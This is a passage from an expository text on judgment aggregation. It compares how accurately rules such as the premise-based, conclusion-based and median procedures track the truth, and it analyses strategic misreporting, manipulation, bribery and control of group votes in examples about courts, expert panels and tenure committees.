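| 1 | Median rule | above 0.618 |
| Unlimited | Conclusion-based procedure | above 0.707 |

If a premise is false, the probability that each of these rules gives the correct answer approaches 1 as the group grows, for any competence above one-half. A large group whose competence is below the threshold is therefore wrong exactly when both premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, the group's accuracy levels off at 75%.

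The best rule is less clear for smaller groups. Hartmann and colleagues calculated accuracy for groups of up to about forty members with competences from 0.56 to 0.8. In small groups of weak judges, majorities for a false premise often arose by chance, so rules that gave the conclusion more weight did better. At a competence of 0.64, the premise-based procedure overtook them as groups grew. At 0.8, the rules hardly differed in accuracy.

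Hartmann and colleagues also asked whether a council that fears building a harmful harbour should give the conclusion more weight. They gave every correct decision a value of 1, a wrong refusal 0 and a wrong approval −0.5 or −1. With eleven members, a competence of 0.7 and premises that are each true 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure still had the highest expected value. This result depends partly on those figures, because both premises are true in almost half of the cases and a cautious rule can therefore reject many good projects.

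### When the median rule gives the most probable answer

The panel of seventeen cannot use these results to choose a rule, because its agenda has no premises that settle the rest. It can instead look for the consistent judgment set that would make the experts' votes most probable, a method known as *maximum likelihood*.

Suppose every answer from every expert is right with the same probability p, above one-half, and that all 85 answers are independent given the truth. If the true judgment set agrees with s of the answers, the probability of the votes is

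pˢ × (1 − p)⁸⁵⁻ˢ

Each extra agreement multiplies the probability of the votes by p/(1 − p), so the votes are most probable if the true set is the consistent set with the greatest total support, which is the outcome of the median rule. If all 18 consistent sets were equally likely before the vote, this set is also the most likely to be true. With p = 0.7, a lead of 49 to 48 in total support makes the set that accepts all five propositions 7/3 times as likely to be true as the set that accepts only C and E (about 57% compared with 24%).

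Unlike this error model, Hartmann and Sprenger's assumes that people make mistakes only about premises and derive their conclusions from them. A judge's verdict then adds no evidence to her findings, and the most probable set of judgments is found by taking the majority view on each premise and deriving the conclusion. The median rule treats the verdict as further evidence. That makes sense if the judges have some separate way to tell whether the defendant is liable, but it counts the same evidence twice if they simply apply the law to their findings.

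The median rule's model also implies that people will often contradict themselves, because each answer can go wrong by itself, yet the theory assumes they never do. With p = 0.7, a judge's three answers would satisfy the law with probability 0.496 if the defendant is liable, 0.616 if exactly one premise is true and 0.664 if neither is. If the court hears only from judges whose answers satisfy the law, it has to correct for these differences. In the court case, the correction breaks the median rule's three-way tie in favour of 111, which becomes the most probable set at about 45%. Rankings need no such correction, because renaming the options can turn any ranking into any other.

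If members differ in competence, each answer should have a weight proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is that member's probability of being right on that proposition. The weight is 0.41 when p is 0.6, 0.85 when p is 0.7 and 2.20 when p is 0.9. A member who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, and the answer of a member who guesses has no weight. Dietrich classifies truth-tracking rules of this kind as scoring rules.

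Small differences in competence can change the result. Suppose the panel's experts are right with probability 0.75 about whether there is both a leak and a filter failure (D), and with probability 0.7 about everything else. The majority of five votes against D now has a weight of 5 × 1.10 = 5.5, and the two majorities of three votes for the wells have a combined weight of 6 × 0.85 = 5.1. Accepting only C and E becomes the most probable outcome. The experts' reliability on each proposition is therefore a natural basis for the weights in the weighted median rule, although the panel usually has to guess how reliable its members are.

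### Shared mistakes and linked premises

The panel's votes are evidence against independent errors. Every expert gave the same answer for both wells. If errors were independent, an expert with p = 0.7 would do this with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 even if the two wells are in fact alike, and all seventeen would do so in about one panel in ten thousand. The experts more likely formed one opinion about the leak and applied it to both wells. Counting the wells as one piece of evidence favours accepting only C and E, as the median rule did when the wells were given less weight.

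Mistakes can also spread between people. Suppose each judge copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone, with a 0.7 chance of being right. When the leader is wrong, each judge is still more likely to be right than wrong only if they copy less than about 29% of the time. If they copy more often, a large court repeats the leader's error.

Misleading evidence has a similar effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call the jury theorem "inapplicable in its current form" because its two main assumptions are hard to justify together. Judges who have seen the same forged contract tend to be wrong together, so their errors are not independent. We can restore independence by considering only cases with that forgery, but in those cases they may be wrong more often than right.

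Suppose the evidence on each premise has a 0.2 probability of being misleading, independently of the evidence on the other premise. Judges are right about a premise with probability 0.3 when its evidence is misleading and 0.8 when it is not, which averages 0.7. If both premises are true, the accuracy of both the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedure approaches 0.64 as the court grows, because each succeeds only when neither body of evidence is misleading. If the judges' errors were independent and their average competence were the same, the accuracy of the premise-based procedure would approach 1 and that of the conclusion-based procedure would approach 0. At least for these figures, the large gap between the procedures therefore results from assuming independent errors.

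Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it is safer to overestimate an advisory board's competence than to underestimate it, but shared errors also weaken this advice. In their model, a mayor combines the board's votes with an estimate of its members' competence. A mayor whose estimate is too high mostly follows the majority on each premise, which is nearly the best policy in the model, while one whose estimate is too low ignores useful votes. But if one flawed report has misled the whole board, even a clear majority is weak evidence, and a mayor who overestimates the members will be more confident in their mistake.

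A single judge's errors on the two premises may be linked as well. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002), the working paper behind the 2005 article, considers the extreme case of judges who are either right about both premises or wrong about both. Contradictory majorities then never arise, and the two procedures always agree. With three judges who each have a competence of 0.7, both procedures are right with probability 0.784 if both premises are true, which is higher than before for either procedure. The probability is also 0.784 if neither premise is true, but this is lower than before, because a judge who is wrong about both premises then accepts liability.

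The truth of the two premises may also be linked, as when both depend on the state of the economy. Hartmann and colleagues tested this case for groups of seven, assuming the conclusion was true 30% of the time. Rules that gave the conclusion little weight generally remained best when competence was two-thirds, but when it was three-fifths, rules that gave the conclusion a weight close to the median rule's did better.

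### Voters who want the right answer

So far we have assumed that members report what they think. Even members who all want the truth may have a reason not to. A member's vote matters only when it changes the result, and the fact that it would do so is evidence about what the others know.

Suppose one claim in five involves an obligation, and each of three judges privately examines a different document that points the right way with probability 0.7. One judge's document points to an obligation. Under majority voting, her vote matters only if her colleagues split. If they vote as their documents indicate, a split means that two of the three documents favour an obligation. Because obligations are rare, the probability of one is then only 0.37, so she should vote no despite her document. If the court requires unanimity to find an obligation, a judge's vote matters only when both colleagues vote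 yes. The probability of an obligation is then 0.76 if her own document also favours one and 0.37 if it does not, so every judge can vote as her document indicates, and the court uses all the information it has.

*Judgment aggregation in search for the truth* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters 2014) analyses this problem for several issues at once. The voters in its model have private information, share a preference for true collective judgments and vote strategically. A quota rule makes efficient use of all their information in some cases but not in others. *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues* (Bozbay 2019) considers two linked issues. In this approach, a high threshold can compensate for a claim's low initial probability, whether or not it also prevents contradictions.

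### Evidence from real groups

The best-known evidence that aggregation works is Francis Galton's 1907 report, recalled by Dietrich and List, on a competition at an English agricultural fair. About 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75%. The average individual error was far larger. The competition asked only one question, so people did not have to make their answers to connected questions consistent.

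Real votes on connected questions show that majorities can produce a combination of answers that few voters support. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three environmental propositions on the 1990 California ballot. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but less than 6% of the voters sampled had chosen that combination. If a law had made a further decision depend on those three results, the voters as a group would probably have contradicted themselves. The study cannot show which rule would have been more accurate, because there are no correct answers to check the votes against.

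Bonnefon's experiments have the same limitation because they recorded which procedure people preferred, and the hotel reviews had no correct ratings to compare the results with. A direct test would give groups connected questions with known answers, record each member's full judgment set, and apply several rules to the same votes. It would also have to measure how often members make the same mistakes, and whether they derive their conclusions from the premises or judge the conclusions separately, since the theoretical ranking of the rules depends on both.

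## Which rules give people reason to misreport

Under the premise-based procedure, the court in the contract case finds the defendant liable, although judge 2 thinks he did not do the act. She can prevent that verdict by falsely denying the obligation. Only judge 1 then accepts it, so the court finds no obligation and the defendant wins. Judge 3, who thinks there was no obligation, can also make the defendant win by falsely denying that he did the act.

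Researchers call such lies *manipulation*, and a rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can gain by lying. These judges want the group to adopt their own answers, whereas the voters in the previous section misreported to help the group find the truth.

### What a member wants

Endriss points out that members submit judgments, not preferences, so we must assume something about judge 2's preferences before we can say that she has a reason to lie. If she cares only about the verdict, she benefits from lying. If she cares equally about all three questions and wants the court to agree with her on as many as possible, she gains nothing. Her own view is 100. Honesty leads to 111 and the lie leads to 010, and each differs from her view on two questions. The lie gets her the verdict she wants but makes the court wrong, in her view, about the obligation.

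A member has *Hamming preferences* if she wants to minimise the Hamming distance between the outcome and her own judgment set. *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, shows that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for such members if the agenda has a single conclusion that is true exactly when all the premises are. Lying about a premise can only move the group's answer on that premise away from the member's own. If the lie changes the outcome, she loses agreement with the group on at least one premise and can gain it only on the conclusion.

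With a second conclusion, the lie can bring the court's decisions closer to the judge's own views. *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan and Endriss, 2020) gives an example in which the court also decides whether the two premises are either both true or both false. Judge 2 thinks the answer is no. If she reports honestly, the court answers yes to every question and matches her views only on the obligation. If she denies the obligation, the court matches her views on both liability and the new question, so she gets two matches instead of one.

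Many other preferences are possible, but most of the theory assumes only that they *respect closeness*, meaning that a member likes one outcome at least as much as another if it agrees with her on every question where the other does. Both versions of judge 2 have preferences that respect closeness.

### Why consistent rules are open to manipulation

Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a rule with a single outcome is strategy-proof for all preferences that respect closeness if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. The two conditions are sufficient because independence lets a member consider each proposition separately, and monotonicity means that reporting her true answer can only help that answer.

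For the other direction, suppose a rule violates one of the two conditions. Then the group accepts some answer in one profile and rejects it in another, even though everyone who gave that answer in the first profile also gives it in the second. If we change the members' reports from the first profile to the second one at a time, some member's change must switch the group's decision from acceptance to rejection. Suppose she cares only about this answer. If her second report contains the answer and is honest, she wants the group to accept it, so she does better by submitting her first report. If her second report does not contain the answer, neither does her first. In that case, if her first report is honest, she wants the group to reject the answer, so she does better by submitting her second.

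Majority voting and the other quota rules pass this test, as does taking the median of each variable when the group combines numerical estimates. But these methods can give inconsistent results. Dietrich and List also showed that if chains of conditional inference connect every answer on an agenda to every other, dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that always give complete and consistent outcomes and let every answer win in some profile.

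The court's agenda has no such chains from no to yes, so the court can avoid both manipulation and dictatorship by answering yes to a question only when every judge does. But no majority-preserving rule satisfies independence on this agenda, so every such rule gives some judge a reason to lie in some profile.

The median and Slater rules both minimise Hamming distances, but they are not strategy-proof even for members with Hamming preferences. Botan and Endriss cite a 2016 proof by Athanasoglou that this is so even for rankings, once there are more than three options. Under the median rule, suppose the two leading outcomes differ on three propositions, and a member agrees with the runner-up on two of them. She prefers the runner-up, but her honest report gives the leader a vote on the third proposition. If she reports the runner-up as her own view, she moves that vote to the runner-up, which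 is enough to overturn a lead of one.

No single expert on the panel of seventeen can gain this way under the median rule, but one can under leximax. Leximax accepts only C and E, which differs on three propositions from the view of the four experts who accept A, B and E. Suppose one of the four claims to accept all five propositions. The majority against D then falls from eleven to ten, no larger than the majorities for A, B and E. Leximax now accepts all five, because that outcome agrees with three of these majorities of ten (for A, B and E), while accepting only C and E agrees with two (for E and against D). The new outcome differs from her real view on only two propositions. Botan and Endriss use the same lie in a version of the panel with sixteen members.

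### When the majority set is consistent

Botan and Endriss study a weaker guarantee called *majority-strategyproofness*, which rules out profitable lies whenever the majority set is consistent either before or after the lie. They prove that every additive majority rule, including the median, Slater and leximax rules, meets it if the group has an odd number of members and they have Hamming preferences.

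Suppose a member's lie turns an inconsistent majority set into a consistent one, which the group then adopts. Her lie can reverse only majorities of a single vote that agreed with her. If it reverses k of them, the new majority set is k steps further from her real view than the old one. If she had been honest, the rule could still have chosen the new set by overruling those k majorities, which are the narrowest possible. The outcome it chooses when she is honest must do at least as well under the rule, so it overrules at most k majorities. That outcome is therefore at most k steps from the old majority set, and no further from her real view than the outcome she gets by lying. A similar argument covers lies that start from a consistent majority set.

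The group can therefore check after the vote whether the majority set is consistent. If it is, nobody has improved the outcome by lying alone. This check does not rule out the lie under leximax, because the panel's majority judgments are inconsistent both before and after it.

The minimal profile change rule lacks this guarantee. In one of Botan and Endriss's examples, only three judgment sets are permitted and each of three members holds a different one. The second and third members' sets tie, at distances of 4 and 5 respectively from the first member's. If the first member reports the second's set, the majority set becomes consistent and the tie disappears, which spares her the more distant set. The guarantee holds for the Condorcet and ranked agenda rules if members lie only when they are sure not to lose by it, however the group breaks ties. But a member who fears the worst of several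 tied outcomes may lie to secure a middling one.

The check also assumes that people lie alone. Botan, Novaro and Endriss study coordinated lying in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*. When people coordinate, even majority voting on unrelated propositions is open to manipulation. Suppose five people vote on three proposals. Two support all three, and each of the others supports a different one. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, so each of the other three disagrees with two results. If those three vote against everything, all the proposals fail, and each of them disagrees with only one result. Two people cannot both gain by lying together, because every result they reverse goes against the real view of at least one of them.

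### Compromise and exaggeration

Botan and colleagues prove that no rule that follows either of their two egalitarian principles is strategy-proof. One principle is to help the member furthest from the outcome, and the other is to make everybody's distance from it as equal as possible. Suppose two students are choosing paintings, and they can buy none, the first two, the first three or all six. One wants none and the other wants the first three. Under either principle, they buy the first two. If the second student claims to want all six, they buy the first three, as she wanted.

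The principles differ in whether cruder tactics can work. Under MaxHamming, nobody can gain by staying away or by reporting the opposite of what she believes on every proposition, however members compare tied outcomes. When a member stays away, the rule no longer has to keep the outcome close to her views, so her absence cannot bring it closer.

Under MaxEq, both tactics can work. Suppose a teacher can buy nothing, toy 1, toys 3 and 4, toys 2 to 4, or all five toys. One child wants none of them, and another wants toys 2 to 4. MaxEq selects toys 3 and 4, which are at distances of 2 and 1 from the two children's views. If the first child claims to want all five, MaxEq selects toy 1 alone, which is at distance 4 from both reported views, and the first child ends up with one unwanted toy instead of two.

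MaxHamming's guarantee is useful against people who boycott a vote or reverse all their answers. It doesn't prevent moderate exaggeration, such as a student who wanted three paintings asking for six, which is probably more tempting.

### Whether difficulty protects

A member may be able to gain by lying but find it hard to work out which lie to tell. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) show in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that this can happen under the premise-based procedure. The group can compute its outcome quickly, but deciding whether a member with Hamming preferences can gain by lying is NP-complete. She has to give up agreement with the outcome on some premises to gain agreement on conclusions. If the conclusions are long logical formulas, finding the right premises to give up can be as hard as the satisfiability problem.

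*Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) proves that the manipulation problem for the median rule is complete for the higher class Σ₂ᵖ. Even checking whether a proposed lie works requires solving an NP-complete problem. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and colleagues) extends this result to the Slater, MaxHamming, Young and minimal profile change rules. It holds even if the manipulator wants only a single answer.

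They also wrote a program that searches for such lies with the same kind of guess-and-check method they use to compute Condorcet outcomes. They tested it on the 405 sets of real rankings from their earlier test of computing outcomes, again with a limit of 30 minutes per case. The first voter in each set was the manipulator, who wanted her favourite option ranked first in every outcome.

| Rule | Cases solved | Goal achievable | Goal impossible |
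|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 241 | 40 | 201 |
| Slater | 169 | 66 | 103 |
| Median | 89 | 61 | 28 |
| Minimal profile change | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| MaxHamming | 44 | 29 | 15 |

A simpler version, which ruled out one report at a time, solved only 56 cases for the Slater rule and 43 for the Young rule. Most of the improvement came from cases in which no report could achieve the goal, so the program had to exclude every one.

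These figures do not measure how often voters gain by misreporting. The unsolved cases may differ from the solved ones, and "achievable" includes cases where an honest report would also have put the voter's favourite first. *Collective Decision Making via Automated Reasoning* (Conati, 2025) describes the algorithms as practically viable. That seems generous for the median rule, because the program left more than three-quarters of the cases undecided, although a manipulator would need to solve only one.

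Worst-case hardness protects a group poorly, mainly because a manipulator needs only a method that works on her own profile. The theorems imply only that, if P and NP differ, no quick method works on every profile. Judge 2 has three alternative reports to consider, and she can check them by hand. A larger group can't assume it is safe either, since Conati notes that a case need not get harder as it gets larger.

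### Bribery and control

An outsider can also influence the result through *bribery*, by paying some members to change their reports. Suppose the factory's owner wants the panel to find no leak. Under the median rule, the owner need only pay any one of the ten experts who think solvent has reached the wells to report only C and E. Conati and colleagues show that deciding whether bribery can succeed is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all five rules in the table, but the owner in this example could work it out by simple addition.

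*Control* means changing the terms of the vote instead of the members' answers. The owner could exclude from the panel one of the six experts who accept everything, which would also make the median rule accept only C and E. Another form of control is adding or removing propositions on the agenda. De Haan proves that deciding whether an outsider can get a better result this way under the median rule is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the panel example, this is also easy to do, because dropping the southern well from the agenda is enough.

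### What a manipulator has to know

So far we have assumed that the liar knows how everybody else will vote. Terzopoulou and Endriss instead suppose that people lie only if, as far as they know, the lie could help and could not hurt. In their example, five professors decide by majority whether a colleague is excellent in research, teaching and service, and grant tenure only if all three answers are yes. If all five voted honestly, research and teaching would each pass 3 to 2 and service would pass 4 to 1. Alice, one of the professors, thinks the colleague is excellent in research and service but not in teaching, so she opposes tenure.

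If Alice cares only about tenure, she can answer no to every question without knowing how the others vote, because this may block tenure and can never help the candidate. But suppose she cares most about tenure and also wants the minutes to be accurate. If she falsely denies that the research is excellent, and tenure would have failed anyway because of teaching, her lie may only make the minutes inaccurate. She can lie safely only if she knows that her vote on research decides the outcome. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that, for people with preferences like these, withholding a negligible amount of information makes the premise-based procedure strategy-proof.

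Lack of information also protects the plurality-voter rule from manipulation. A member who knows that hardly anyone shares her judgment set can support a more popular one that is close to it. If she knows nothing about the others' judgments, her own set might be one vote short of winning, so abandoning it always risks a worse result. If people can manipulate a rule with little information, they can also manipulate it with more.

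These results depend on people being extremely cautious. If Alice were fairly sure of her colleagues' votes, she might accept a small risk to the minutes in order to block the appointment. Small groups also tend to discuss a case before they vote, so judge 2 will often know enough about the other two judges' views to see that her lie would work.
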